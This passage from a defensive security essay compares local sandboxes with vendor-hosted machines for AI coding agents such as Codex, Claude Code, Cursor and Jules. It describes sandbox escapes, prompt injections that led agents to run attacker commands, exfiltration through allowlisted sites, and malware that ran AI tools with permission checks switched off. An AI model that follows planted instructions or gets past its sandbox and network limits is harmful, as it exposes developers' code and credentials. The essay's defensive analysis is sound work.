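The other three had different causes. Codex kept a list of commands it considered safe to run without approval, but it checked only a command's name, not its arguments. One Git command on the list normally just displays information, but some of its options make it do more. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI all left Docker's socket within the agent's reach, so the agent could use Docker to do things it could not do directly. Antigravity's macOS sandbox blocked only the operations on a list, and the list was incomplete.

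In each case, code could run on the developer's computer without the sandbox's limits. Cohen and colleagues list five of the seven flaws as fixed, including all three in Cursor and the one in Codex, for which OpenAI paid a high-severity bounty. Google downgraded the two Antigravity reports as hard to exploit, because an attacker would need to trick the user or get them to trust a repository with planted instructions. That seems a weak reason for a coding tool, since developers open strangers' repositories all the time.

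A hosted machine would have contained the immediate harm in all seven. An attacker who escapes a sandbox inside a virtual machine is still inside the virtual machine, and Docker there controls only that machine. Attackers would also have had less to exploit, because Ruth's editor and its extensions don't run on the hosted machine.

But running the agent on a hosted machine would only have delayed some of the harm. An editor task or a hook setting is an ordinary project file. If the agent commits one to its branch, and Ruth pulls the branch and opens it in her editor, the file is on her laptop, where the same editor can act on it. The altered copy of Python would probably not travel, because projects normally tell Git to ignore the folder that holds it. Whether the harm comes back depends on which files the agent delivers and who reads them first.

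Cohen and colleagues did not report on Claude Code. Its sandbox blocks commands from writing to several files of this kind, including editor settings, Git hooks and configuration, and shell startup files, but the documented protections don't include the folder with the project's own copy of Python. The list of read-only folders that OpenAI gave for Codex in June 2026 was shorter. Lists like these improve as researchers report new cases, so they are rarely complete.

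An agent's reach has to include whatever other programs will do with its files, or the first of the six premises fails. Nobody has a full list of those programs for a laptop, but the list is much shorter on a hosted machine, at least until the work comes back to the laptop.

### A repository with nothing malicious in it

Reviewing a repository before giving it to an agent is not a reliable substitute for isolation. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI, using a repository whose files would all pass a code review. When asked to get the project running, Claude Code followed the setup notes, met an ordinary error message and ran the fix recommended in it. The fix fetched a value from outside the repository and ran it as a command, which gave the researchers a remote shell on the developer's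 machine.

The malicious code arrived only at run time, so a scanner would have found none, and the attacker could have swapped it at any moment without changing the repository. The shell ran under the developer's account, which exposed every secret in the shell variables and would have let an attacker install something permanent. Researchers staged this as a demonstration and don't mention finding it in real attacks.

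They also don't say whether Claude Code's sandbox was on. It was probably off, which is the default. With the sandbox on and a person answering the prompts, its documented network rules should have stopped both the fetch and the outgoing connection. So this case supports hardening a laptop as much as moving the agent to a vendor-hosted machine.

On a hosted machine, the agent would have followed the same notes and run the same fix, but there would have been little to steal. The developer was trying out a stranger's public project, so even the code on the machine would have belonged to the attacker. Hosted machines are most clearly better for this kind of task, and would be worth using for strangers' repositories even if all other work stayed local.

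The protection weakens if the developer reuses an environment. Any command Claude runs can read a cloud session's variables, and an account with only one environment uses it for every session. If Ruth had put an API key in those variables for the invoicing program, code in the stranger's project could have read it. She would need a separate, empty environment for unfamiliar code.

### The Nx packages

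On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several packages of Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, on npm, and the attack had many victims. They used a publishing token they had stolen through a flaw in the project's automated workflows. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the project's own account, puts Nx at about 6 million installs a week and says the malicious versions were available for four hours. *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025), a report the security firm StepSecurity published the day after the attack, says they were available for just over five hours.

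The packages ran a script as soon as someone installed them. It collected shell variables and GitHub and npm tokens, then looked for AI tools on the computer (Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q) and ran them with permission checks switched off to search the disk for more sensitive files. It uploaded the results to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. Kurmi calls it the first documented malware to use installed AI tools this way.

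The AI tools added less to the attack than the headlines suggested. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud-security company Wiz based on data from more than a thousand of the cases, found that about half the victims had at least one of the tools. Claude refused nearly a quarter of the requests. Nearly a quarter of the Gemini runs failed because Gemini stays inside the project folder by default, a small piece of evidence that even a simple local limit helps. The AI search succeeded in under a quarter of cases, and the 20,000 leaked files contained fewer than 100 valid secrets.

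The ordinary part of the script did far more damage. It published secrets from more than 1,700 users, including at least a GitHub token from each, and researchers verified over 2,000 secrets. Almost 90% of the GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the repositories. The attackers used leaked tokens to make public more than 6,700 private repositories in at least 480 accounts.

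If Ruth's agent had installed the bad version on a hosted machine during setup, the script would have run there with administrator rights but found no SSH key, npm token or AWS login. Claude Code also keeps her GitHub token outside the virtual machine and serves GitHub requests only for the repositories attached to the session, so the upload to a new repository would probably have failed. The script could still have read the invoicing code and any environment variables, and with a different way of sending data out, it might have got them past the network limits.

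But the script also ran, with the user's full access, for anyone who typed the install command themselves, and neither a local sandbox around the agent nor a hosted machine would have prevented this. A developer who delegates tasks to the cloud but still runs the project on a laptop will usually install the same packages in both places. The hosted machine removes the risk only from the agent's installs. To remove the rest, Ruth would have to stop running the project locally or keep fewer credentials on the laptop. Strumpflohner recommends the second option, and advises developers to avoid storing tokens in plain text and to check regularly what is stored on their machines.

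### What goes to the hosted machine anyway

Secrets committed to the repository are on the hosted machine from the start. They appear to be common, since Wiz found thousands of working credentials in the private repositories that attackers made public in the Nx case. Deleting a password from a file doesn't remove it from the project's history, which is copied to the machine with the code. Cancelling the old password and issuing a new one is the only dependable remedy, wherever the agent runs.

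The source code goes to the hosted machine too, and for a software company it may be worth more than anything else on the laptop. The agent can read all of it there, just as it can in a local sandbox, so the protection has to come from limits on where the code can be sent.

Files that exist only on the laptop can also reach the vendor's machine when Claude Code uploads the local repository instead of copying it from GitHub. Anthropic explains that Claude Code uploads the repository if the GitHub app is missing, even when the user has connected GitHub in another way, so Ruth could easily expect a copy from GitHub and get an upload. A setting can also force an upload, which is how people with code on GitLab or Bitbucket send it to a cloud session.

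An upload never includes files that Git does not track. As of November 2026, Claude Code on macOS, Linux and WSL (the Linux system inside Windows) also leaves out uncommitted changes to files with certain names, including `.env` files, `.tfvars` files (settings for the infrastructure tool Terraform), `id_rsa` and anything ending in `.pem`. It does not do this on native Windows. Claude Code also leaves out changes to files that Git handles through a filter, such as large files stored separately. A notice lists the omitted files, and the session gets the last committed version of each, if there is one.

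Suppose Ruth's project has a `.env` file that Git tracks, with an old test password committed in it. This morning she replaced that password with the production one but did not commit the change. If she sends the task from her Mac, the old password is sent with it, but the new one is not. From native Windows, the new password is sent too, unless she first reverts the change or sets it aside with `git stash`. If Git ignored the file, as it should, neither password would be sent this way. But if she had typed the production password into an ordinary tracked code file, it would be sent from any system, because the exception depends on the file's name, not its contents.

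The history in an upload can contain old work that Ruth never pushed. If the upload exceeds 100 MB, Claude Code tries the current branch alone, then a single snapshot of the files without history. If that is still too big, the upload fails. Ruth can avoid the upload by installing the GitHub app on the repository and pushing her branch, so that the session starts from what is already on GitHub.

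## Internet access from the hosted machine

A hosted machine has a copy of the project, and an agent with an open internet connection can send that copy, along with any secrets Ruth has added for the session, to anyone. The third premise, that the hosted machine gets back less than the move took away, therefore depends heavily on egress, the traffic that leaves the machine.

Egress limits also matter more on a hosted machine because nobody is there to approve commands. According to Cursor's *Secrets & Network*, its hosted agents have internet access by default and run every terminal command automatically, unlike the agent in its editor. The product is meant to free the developer to do other work, so the network setting has to replace the approval prompt as a safeguard.

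OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, as it read in May 2026, lists the risks as prompt injection, theft of code or secrets, malware or vulnerable code, and material with licence restrictions. All but theft come from content the agent brings in. An allowlist does little about these, because the sites a project needs are often sites where strangers publish packages and README files.

### What each product allows

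| Product | Network while the agent works, by default | What the user can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud, older containers (May 2026) | None | Off, or on with a list of domains and an optional limit to read-only requests |
| Codex cloud, reusable environments (October 2026) | Depends on the environment's settings | Options include a "Package managers" preset and custom domains only |
| Copilot cloud agent (2026) | GitHub's own hosts and a recommended allowlist | Add addresses, drop the recommended list, or turn the firewall off |
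| Claude Code cloud sessions (July 2026) | About 200 listed addresses | No access, the default list, a custom list, or any domain |
| Jules (July 2026) | Internet access | Google's FAQ mentions no setting |

Until September 2026, Codex had the strictest default of the four, with the model working offline after setup. On 3 June 2025, OpenAI added the option to turn on internet access for an environment. Willison (2025), in *Codex agent internet access*, called it sensible to leave access off by default and offer an allowlist to people who turned it on.

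The default is less clear since the September redesign. CodeReport Global advises users to start with the "Package managers" preset or with custom domains only, where their workspace allows it. Its guide covers neither an offline agent phase nor a limit on request types. Both may still exist, but users should check the setting rather than assume the old default carried over.

Companies seem to have gained some control since May, when PromptArmor complained that users configured environments themselves with limited oversight by administrators. A workspace's security settings can now restrict what an environment can reach. A separate setting for cloud access determines who may start cloud tasks and does not affect where a task's commands can connect. It is off by default for Enterprise workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* as it read in November 2026.

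Claude Code applies the same access level to the setup script and the agent, so if Ruth chooses no access, her package installs fail. She apparently can't install packages first and then cut the connection, because changing the allowed addresses makes Anthropic run the setup script again. Anthropic called the default level "Trusted" in July 2026 but had renamed it "Limited" by December. Moving from the local sandbox to a cloud session can loosen the network limit, because the sandbox asks Ruth about each new domain, while a cloud session allows about 200 addresses without asking.

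Copilot has had limited internet access since its public preview. In July 2025 GitHub gave repositories their own controls over it. Organisation owners can now force the firewall on or off for every repository, or stop repositories from allowing additional addresses, but by default each repository decides both. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command that tried to reach it. The warning could help a team notice an attack if someone reads it.

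A single permissive environment can put other work at risk. PromptArmor found in May 2026 that when a user started a Codex task from Slack or the issue tracker Linear, Codex chose the environment and the user could not set it in advance. An attacker whose text reached such a task could try to steer it towards an environment with weak network limits or more sensitive contents.

### OpenAI's example of a stolen commit

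OpenAI illustrates the danger with an example in which a user asks Codex to fix a GitHub issue. In the issue, someone reports that a short script fails and asks the reader to run it and share the output. The script posts the project's latest commit to an outside server. OpenAI says this leaks the last commit message, but the command would also send the changed lines of code. If that commit had replaced one test password with another, the server would receive both.

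The script doesn't exploit a bug in Codex, and running a reported script is a normal step in fixing a bug. The outcome depends on the network setting, as the table shows for the older Codex environments. The table's last column assumes that the attacker knows the setting and adapts.

| Codex setting | OpenAI's example as written | An attack adapted to the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Blocked | Blocked |
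| On, with only the domains the project needs | Blocked | Blocked, unless one of those sites accepts data from strangers |
| On, "common dependencies", all request types | Blocked, because the server is not listed | Can succeed through a listed site |
| On, all domains, read-only requests | Blocked, because the script sends a POST request | Can succeed, with the data written into a web address |
| On, all domains, all request types | Succeeds | Succeeds |

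Setting internet access to "off" blocks it only during the agent phase. In the older Codex design, the setup script ran with full internet access while the repository was on the machine, so a malicious package could have sent the code out before the model started.

Claude Code's default list would also stop the example as written, because the example's server is not on it. Copilot's firewall should stop it too, since the command comes from the agent's shell and the server fits none of the categories GitHub recommends. On Jules, as Google describes it, only the model's own judgement could stop the command.

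Another advantage of a network limit is that it doesn't depend on how the attack deceived the agent. Willison (2026) described an attack in August in which the model never followed any instruction from the malicious website, and the exploit came from the agent's working environment. Training a model to recognise planted instructions wouldn't help much against such an attack.

### Why a long allowlist leaks

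To get past an allowlist, an attacker may need only an account on one of the sites it permits. OpenAI's "common dependencies" list had 71 domains when Willison counted them in June 2025, and it still had 71 in May 2026. Most are for software dependencies, such as the package registries for Python and JavaScript and the download sites of Linux distributions. But the list includes github.com, gitlab.com and sourceforge.net, where anyone can open an account and publish files, and docker.io and quay.io, where anyone can upload a container image. It also includes google.com and microsoft.com, which cover far more than software packages.

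Planted text could tell Ruth's agent to upload the invoicing code to one of these sites using the attacker's login. The network filter would allow the upload because the site is permitted, and the code would end up in the attacker's account. Keeping Ruth's credentials off the machine wouldn't help, because the attack doesn't use them. PromptArmor demonstrated this against Claude Cowork, sending files through Anthropic's own API, a trusted destination, to an attacker's Anthropic account.

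Attackers can run their own servers under some of the domains on OpenAI's published list. For example, customers of Microsoft's cloud can give a rented server an address that ends in azure.com, which is on the list. PromptArmor reported that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had demonstrated stealing data from Codex through azure.com, and that the attack still worked in May 2026. PromptArmor rated the "common dependencies" setting a high risk and unrestricted access a critical one. It rated a list that users write themselves a medium risk, because users have to judge which sites an attacker could use.

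Anthropic's list is longer, but its entries are more precise. An entry normally covers one host unless a leading asterisk extends it to every subdomain, so the plain azure.com entry should exclude servers that customers rent on Azure. But the July 2026 list had an asterisk entry for amazonaws.com, and any Amazon cloud customer can get storage or a server under that name. It also had several addresses for Datadog and Sentry, monitoring services that receive data from their customers' programs. These risks are inferences from the list, not reported attacks, and Anthropic's network proxy filters content, which might catch some attempts to exploit them.

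Path rules can narrow an allowlist further. In Copilot's firewall, a team can allow a single folder on a web host, and requests to other folders on that host fail. This often lets the team admit only the publisher it trusts, whereas a domain entry admits every account on the site. Someone has to find out which paths each package tool uses.

PromptArmor recommends leaving Codex's internet access off. If a task needs it, the firm suggests starting from an empty allowlist, adding only vetted domains, and making a new environment for each kind of work.

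### What the read-only limit changes

Every web request has a method that tells the server what the sender wants. GET asks for a page or file, HEAD asks only for information about it, and OPTIONS asks which requests the server accepts. POST, PUT and PATCH normally send data to be stored or processed, and DELETE removes something. The older Codex environments could restrict the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. That restriction blocks the usual ways of uploading a file or publishing a package, even when the site is on the allowed list and the agent has the attacker's login. Willison thought the limit was wise because any of the 71 domains might offer a way to leak data.

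A GET request can still carry data out, because the agent can put any data in the URL it requests. On most allowlisted sites this doesn't help an attacker, since only the site's owner can see which URLs were requested, so a short allowlist and the read-only limit work well together. They fail when the attacker controls the server that receives the request, such as a rented machine under azure.com.

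An allowlist can also fail when an allowed site stores data contained in the URLs requested from it. Willison (2026) described such a case in January involving the email assistant Superhuman. Text planted in one email caused Superhuman to send out the contents of dozens of others inside image requests. The requests went to docs.google.com, which Superhuman allowed, and Google Forms on that domain stored the data for the attacker, a problem Superhuman has fixed. OpenAI's list includes google.com, and if that entry covers subdomains, as the azure.com attack suggests, a similar route may have been open to Codex.

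The limit may break builds that fetch a dependency straight from a repository, because Git normally uses POST requests even to download code over the web. A developer in a hurry will probably respond by allowing every method, which leaves the allowlist as the only protection.

### Traffic that goes around the limit

According to GitHub, Copilot's firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, which runs shell commands. It doesn't cover MCP servers or anything started by the project's setup steps. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall and that teams should not treat it as a complete solution.

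Suppose Ruth's team has connected Copilot to an MCP server that fetches web pages. If planted text tells Copilot to contact an outside server from the shell, the firewall will block the request and a warning will appear on the pull request. But the firewall would neither block nor report a request made through the MCP server, so planted text may be able to leak part of the invoicing code by having Copilot fetch a page with that code written into its address. This depends on which addresses the MCP server accepts, so a team has to check each MCP server it adds.

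The setup gap resembles the one in the older Codex. The firewall doesn't apply to the setup steps, so a malicious package can run outside it when those steps install it. A program that setup starts and leaves running would apparently stay outside the firewall while the agent works.

Anthropic's design avoids some of this. All outbound internet traffic from a cloud session passes through a proxy, whichever program sent it, and the proxy records the hostnames requested. There are exceptions, and they apply even if Ruth chooses no network access:

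- Connectors to outside services still work.
- GitHub traffic uses a separate proxy, which allows pushes only to the session's working branch.
- Claude Code can still reach Anthropic's API, since the model runs there.

The connectors are the largest of these openings. If Ruth has left her email connector on, Claude could follow planted instructions to email the code to somebody, and no network level would prevent it. Anthropic advises users to remove connectors that a session doesn't need.

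Data can also leave through the developer's browser. Many chat windows display images that the agent refers to, and the browser fetches each image from its address. If the agent writes stolen data into that address, the browser sends the data from the developer's computer, bypassing the hosted machine's network. Rehberger's Embrace The Red post *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* describes this flaw in Devin, another hosted coding agent. In the same tests, Devin investigated a GitHub issue containing malicious text and pasted Jira and Slack tokens into a third-party website.

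### Rehberger's control of Jules

In August 2025 Rehberger published a series of posts about flaws in AI tools, several of them in Jules. According to Willison's *The Summer of Johann*, the 13 August post showed that Jules could leak private data through images in its chat window and through a tool it used to read websites.

Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* describes how an attacker could get in. Rehberger put instructions into a GitHub issue using special characters that people cannot see but Google's Gemini models read as text. When asked to look at the issue, Jules wrote a plan that went ahead without anyone's approval. It then added the extra code specified in the hidden text, compiled it and ran it. Rehberger used a harmless test function, but an attacker could have used the hidden text to request any command. The attack didn't work every time,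 and a careful user could have found signs of it by expanding the steps of Jules's plan.

*Jules AI Kill Chain*, an unsigned secondary account, describes how a hidden instruction in an issue led to the theft of source code and credentials over an unrestricted connection. The most serious result was that the attacker then gained remote control of Jules, which kept fetching new commands from the attacker's server and running them on a machine in Google's cloud.

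The attacker therefore had full use of that machine while the task lasted. The account does not describe the attacker reaching other customers' tasks. It is secondhand but fits Google's description of a virtual machine with internet access.

According to the same account, an allowlist of outside domains would have blocked the theft whatever the model did. That is probably true of a short list, but the azure.com attack on Codex shows that a long one can let the traffic through.

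In February 2024, Rehberger first reported that Gemini models follow invisible text, and Google accepted the report as a valid bug. He reported the effect on Jules in May 2025. Google asked to see his posts before publication but had sent no update by the time they appeared, and Rehberger found no sign of a fix.

The network design seems to have changed little by July 2026, when Google's FAQ still described a machine with internet access. The FAQ tells users to review anything they are unsure about, including files that aren't code, and warns them not to commit secrets. It doesn't mention invisible text, so it doesn't show whether newer Gemini models still follow instructions hidden that way. In 2025, Rehberger advised keeping Jules away from important private code and from issues written by strangers.

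### When the loss is smaller

Defenders of hosted machines can fairly reply that even Rehberger's attack did less damage than it would have on a laptop. An attacker who controls Jules's machine gets one repository and a temporary computer, while one who controls Ruth's Mac also gets her other clients' projects and her credentials, and may keep that access for months.

The reply is strongest for public code on a machine with no secrets, and even PromptArmor accepts unrestricted internet access when the environment holds no sensitive data. It weakens as Ruth adds things such as a database password or a link to a private network. Codex cloud has supported such links through Tailscale's software since its relaunch.

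The reply fails when the code itself is the most valuable thing Ruth has. By default, a local Codex sandbox can read her code but has no internet access to send it out, while a hosted machine with an open connection can send the same code anywhere. The hosted machine is clearly safer for her credentials, but it is safer for her private code only if its network limits are at least as tight as the local ones.

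For the invoicing program, Ruth would do best with internet access during setup and none while the agent runs, which was the default in the older Codex. The closest she can get in Claude Code is a custom list that allows only npm's registry. This still leaves one narrow route for data to leave the machine, because anyone with an npm account can publish a package there and none of Anthropic's access levels limits the agent to reading.

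## Secrets and private networks given to the hosted machine

Few commercial programs will build and pass their tests from their source code alone. Ruth's invoicing program installs two private packages, which requires a token for their registry. Its tests log in to a database, call a payment company's API with a key, fetch sample invoices from Amazon's cloud and get tax rates from a service on the office network. All of this works on her laptop because she is already logged in to everything. On a hosted machine without this access, the installation fails, and most of the tests would fail too. An agent that can't run the tests can't check its own work, so Ruth has a strong reason to give the hosted machine some of this access.

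During Codex's research preview, users complained in an OpenAI forum thread, *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, that they could not build Go projects with private dependencies because their stored secrets were missing once a task began. One user thought this was a bug, but OpenAI had designed Codex that way. In another thread, *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, the first poster had a Python program that needed API keys for several AI models whenever it ran. To get around the restriction, the poster considered storing the keys as ordinary variables or having the setup script copy them across, and recognized that both had the same effect.

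Another user in the second thread gives Codex no keys. The agent runs the unit tests, which need no outside service, and writes integration tests that the user runs locally once the pull request arrives. The code is then the only thing to steal from the hosted machine, but the agent's new code runs on a laptop that holds all the keys.

### Four ways to supply a secret

A vendor can supply a secret as an environment variable, during setup only, through a credential proxy, or as a short-lived cloud identity. These methods differ in whether they prevent a hijacked agent from stealing the secret, and in whether they prevent it from using the access while the task runs, which it can sometimes do without seeing the secret.

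Any command Claude runs in a cloud session can read the session's environment variables, which are named values that programs inherit. Anyone else who uses the environment can read them too, so Anthropic tells companies to keep secrets out of a shared environment's variables. A hijacked agent can copy a key stored there and send it to any address the network limit allows. The attacker can then use the key from another computer until someone cancels it, which may be long after the vendor has deleted the machine.

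In September 2026, Cursor had a partial remedy called a Runtime Secret, a type of variable whose value it replaces with a placeholder in command output, transcripts and commits. This should stop the agent from accidentally committing a key or repeating it in the chat. It protects much less against theft, since a script can still read the variable and send its value elsewhere without printing it.

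A setup-only secret suits Ruth's registry token, because the program needs it only to install packages. The older Codex containers handled secrets like this, and OpenAI still described them this way in June 2026. Cursor's Build Secrets are likewise available only to the Docker build that prepares the machine. A hijacked agent can't find the token unless the package tool saved it in a settings file, as some do, but it can still read the private packages the token fetched. A malicious package can also read the token during setup.

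This protection also depends on a script doing the setup. In the Codex redesign of September 2026, the model helps prepare the environment, so a secret available during setup may be present while the model is working. CodeReport Global describes ordinary variables and a new "network secret" for the redesigned product, but no setup-only secrets.

"Network secret" is a vendor's term for a secret kept behind a credential proxy, a service outside the hosted machine that holds the real key and adds it to approved requests as they leave. In July 2026 Anthropic had no secrets store for cloud environments and told users not to put API keys in them. By December it had introduced network secrets, which Claude can use but not see.

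Suppose Ruth stores her payment key as a network secret and lists the payment company's host beside it. A test on the hosted machine sends the company a request without the key. After the request leaves the machine, Anthropic's proxy checks the host against Ruth's list, adds the key and passes the request on. The reply comes back as if the test had sent the key. According to CodeReport Global, Codex instead gives the program a placeholder, and its proxy swaps in the real value for allowed destinations. The placeholder probably helps with programs that refuse to start without a key.

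A hijacked agent can't steal a key that was never on the machine, but it can still send the payment company any request that the key permits. That might include issuing refunds if Ruth stored her live key instead of a test one. The proxy checks only the host, so Ruth can't set it to allow lookups but block refunds. For that, she has to get a key with fewer permissions from the payment company.

A fourth way stores no long-lived key. With OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for proving identity between services, one service signs a short-lived token that identifies the requester, and another checks the signature. A Cursor agent can get a token signed by Cursor and present it to Amazon's cloud, which gives the agent the access Ruth's company has set up for it. Cursor recommends this over long-lived keys for cloud accounts and internal APIs. A stolen token soon expires, but a hijacked agent could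 still request one and, during the task, do everything the company allows that identity to do.

| How the secret is supplied | What a hijacked agent can steal | What it can do during the task | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | The secret, usable anywhere until someone cancels it | Anything the secret permits | Claude Code (July and December 2026), Codex (October 2026), Cursor (September 2026) |
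| Setup phase only | Nothing, unless setup left a copy on the disk | Nothing with the secret, though it can read what setup fetched | Older Codex containers (June 2026), Cursor (September 2026) |
| Credential proxy | Data that the secret unlocks, but not the secret | Anything the secret permits at the listed hosts | Codex (October 2026), Claude Code (December 2026) |
| Short-lived cloud identity | A token that soon expires, and data it unlocks | Anything the identity permits | Cursor (September 2026) |

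Only the setup-only secret prevents the agent from using the access. With the others, the harm depends largely on what the key allows. A test-mode payment key in a readable variable may well be safer than a live key behind a proxy.

### Where a credential proxy doesn't help

Ruth can't move all her secrets behind Anthropic's proxy, because it never adds stored secrets to requests for the public package registries, including npm's and Python's. If her company keeps its private packages on npm, she still needs a token that commands can read, and it should only allow downloads. The rule also prevents a hijacked agent from using a network secret to publish packages under Ruth's name. The setup script can't use the proxy either, because Claude Code connects to it only after the script has finished. Even if the company has its own registry, Claude would have to install the packages in each new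 session.

These proxies don't normally help with Ruth's database password, because they add credentials to web requests and a program normally talks to a database in the database's own protocol. Codex substitutes the real value only in HTTPS requests on the standard port. Ruth could put the password in a variable, but it would be better not to need a valuable one. Claude can start PostgreSQL, which is already on Anthropic's machines, and fill it with made-up invoices, so that the password is worthless to a thief.

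A network secret also widens the agent's internet access. Claude Code sessions can reach the hosts listed for a secret even if the environment's network level would otherwise block them. A user who chooses a strict level and then stores API keys for three blocked services has opened at least three more hosts, and should check whether a stranger could receive data at any of them.

Wildcard entries are riskier here than on an allowlist, because the proxy adds the key to any request whose host matches. A wildcard on a domain such as amazonaws.com could send the key to a server an attacker rents. This is an inference from how the matching works, not a reported attack. On company plans, members who aren't administrators get a shorter form that accepts a single host and no wildcards, which avoids this risk.

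A secret stays attached to its environment until someone deletes it, and every session there can use it, whoever started the session. Archiving an environment doesn't remove the secret from sessions that are still running. This is convenient for a team, but a key Ruth added in October for one task is still available in December, when a colleague asks Claude to investigate a stranger's bug report in the same environment.

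OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, as it read in September 2026, gives similar advice to companies that build their own products on its agents. It recommends a credential broker, another name for this kind of proxy, and warns that a secret kept in a secrets manager is still exposed to the agent's code once someone injects it into the environment. Even with a broker, one key stays readable on the machine, because the machine needs it to connect to OpenAI. That key can only connect environments, and it is sensible to restrict any credential that has to stay within the agent's reach in the same way.

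### A test of one credential proxy

Most of what is known about these proxies comes from vendors' descriptions. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tried to find a credential from inside a sandbox that used Corvic Security Vault, a proxy belonging to their employer, Corvic AI. Code that the agent runs in the sandbox receives only a connector's name, and the vault adds the credential to requests for that connector's declared host.

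They ran two experiments on 27 September 2026, one with only a GitHub connector and the other with only a connector for FRED, an economic data service. They set the expected result of every probe in advance. The probes searched the environment variables and 12 places on the disk where credentials usually sit. They called echo services, which send back whatever they receive, to check whether the request had included the credential. They also called OpenAI's API, which was unrelated to either connector, and tried the internal addresses where cloud machines can often get their own identity.

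All 16 probes gave the expected result. GitHub answered an authenticated request from code that held no key. The echo services received no credential, OpenAI's API rejected the calls as unauthenticated, and the internal addresses did not respond within six seconds.

The call to FRED failed because the vault put the key in a request header, while FRED expects it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues fairly describe this as a functional failure with a secure outcome. But the FRED experiment is weaker evidence because FRED never accepted the key, so the run can't show that the vault attached it. The evidence that the key went only to the right host comes mainly from the GitHub experiment, which used two echo services and one unrelated API.

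The study did not include an attack on the vault or a hijacked model. The probes checked the usual places for the key, and the researchers say they did not test redirects, which might carry a credential to another host, or a declared host that an attacker had taken over. The study therefore supports only the claim that ordinary code on the machine will not come across the key, and does not show whether a determined attacker could get it.

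The researchers also scored eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The scores are their own judgements, but the pattern is sensible. The score fell from 25 to 4 for a secret pasted into a prompt, and from 20 to 4 for an attacker finding credentials on the machine. It fell only from 25 to 12 for prompt injection. For a connector with too many permissions it fell only from 20 to 15, because a token that can delete things can still do so when a proxy holds it. The researchers recommend that something other than the model check each request's host, method and path, and that a person approve deletions and transfers.

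The vendor also still holds the key when a proxy is used. Kenney and colleagues give the example of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which disclosed in June 2024 that it had detected unauthorised access to secrets stored for its hosted apps. The company advised users to replace their keys.

### Links to a private network

None of the four ways lets Ruth's tests reach the tax-rate service, which has no public address. Anthropic's proxy works only with APIs that accept connections from the internet. To reach the service, the hosted machine needs a connection to the office network.

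Tailscale's software joins computers in different places into one private network, called a tailnet. It is the only VPN option in Codex cloud. OpenAI built the integration without consulting Tailscale. It uses the standard Tailscale product, so the customer's own Tailscale rules determine what Codex can reach on the tailnet.

To set up the link, Ruth creates an authentication key in Tailscale and enters it in the Codex environment's settings. OpenAI requires a reusable key because each new task starts a new machine that has to join the network. Since the key works for any device, anyone who copied it could add their own computer to the office network until the key expired or Ruth revoked it.

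The link carries only some kinds of traffic:

- Codex can make ordinary web requests, over HTTP or HTTPS.
- It can open other TCP connections, such as one to a database, if the program sends them through a particular proxy.
- SSH does not work, and neither do UDP or ICMP (the protocol behind the `ping` command).
- Codex must use IPv4 addresses, or names that resolve to them, because two of Tailscale's own naming features don't work.
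- Devices on the private network can't open connections to the Codex machine.

The lack of SSH closes one common route between servers, but it doesn't protect the many internal systems that people manage through web pages. Companies often secure those pages lightly because outsiders can't open them.

Tailscale warns that by default Codex could reach nearly everything on the customer's network. A tailnet's default access rules let every device connect to every other. A key without a tag, Tailscale's label for a group of devices, also gives the new machine the access of whoever created the key.

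Suppose Ruth's office network uses those original rules. It contains the tax-rate service, the live invoice database, a build server with an admin page, and her laptop, which runs a test copy of the invoicing program for colleagues to open in their browsers. The table shows what a hijacked Codex task could reach with an untagged key, and what it could reach after she has tagged and restricted the key.

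| On the office network | Untagged key, original rules | Tagged key, one permitted service |
|---|---|---|
| Tax-rate service | Can use | Can use, on its web port only |
| Live invoice database | Can connect, but needs a password | No connection |
| Build server's admin page | Can open, and can use if the server trusts the network | No connection |
| Test copy on Ruth's laptop | Can open and use | No connection |
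| Ruth's laptop over SSH | No connection | No connection |

To get from the middle column to the last one, Ruth creates a new key with the tag `tag:codex` and gives the tax-rate service its own tag. She then writes a grant, which is Tailscale's name for an access rule, that lets Codex machines reach that service on one port. She also has to remove the original rule that lets every device connect to every other, because Codex can still reach everything while that rule is in place. This step is easy to miss because the tests pass either way.

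With the untagged key, the hosted machine could reach Ruth's laptop, which the second premise rules out. It could not reach programs that listen only on localhost. But Ruth chose a hosted machine to get the agent off her laptop, and a setting in a different product has given the agent network access to it.

Tailscale also advises customers to set an expiry date on agents' keys and turn on logs of network connections, which require one of its more expensive plans. With the restricted key, a hijacked agent could do little beyond looking up tax rates. But if the permitted service held customer records, the agent could read them over the private link and send them out through any allowed website that accepts data from strangers. Ruth should therefore choose the internet setting and the private link together.

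Other services avoid the reusable key. Tembo, another coding-agent service, connects a session to a customer's tailnet only when the task needs it, with a single-use key it creates at that moment. Namespace, which supplies cloud development machines, registers each one with a short-lived OIDC token and stores no Tailscale key. Neither design leaves a lasting key for an attacker to copy, but the customer's access rules still determine what a connected machine can reach.

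Linking the agent to one service gives it less access than joining it to the whole network. Cursor suggests using Cloudflare Tunnel, in which a program on the office network connects outward to Cloudflare and the agent calls one web address that leads to one internal service. That would suit Ruth's tax-rate service well, but Cursor advises storing the tokens that protect the address as Cursor secrets, which a hijacked agent may be able to read. *Making private MCP servers reachable without making them public* (Kurylenko, 2026) presented OpenAI's own tunnel for MCP servers in June. This tunnel lets ChatGPT and Codex call a connector inside a company's network without exposing it to the internet. It serves the model's tools, so Codex could use it to ask for a tax rate, but it probably wouldn't help Ruth's tests, which call the service themselves.

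### Agents beside live credentials on build runners

In two cases from 2026, agents running on hosted build machines in GitHub Actions could reach valuable credentials. Copilot cloud agent also uses GitHub Actions, but neither case involved Copilot.

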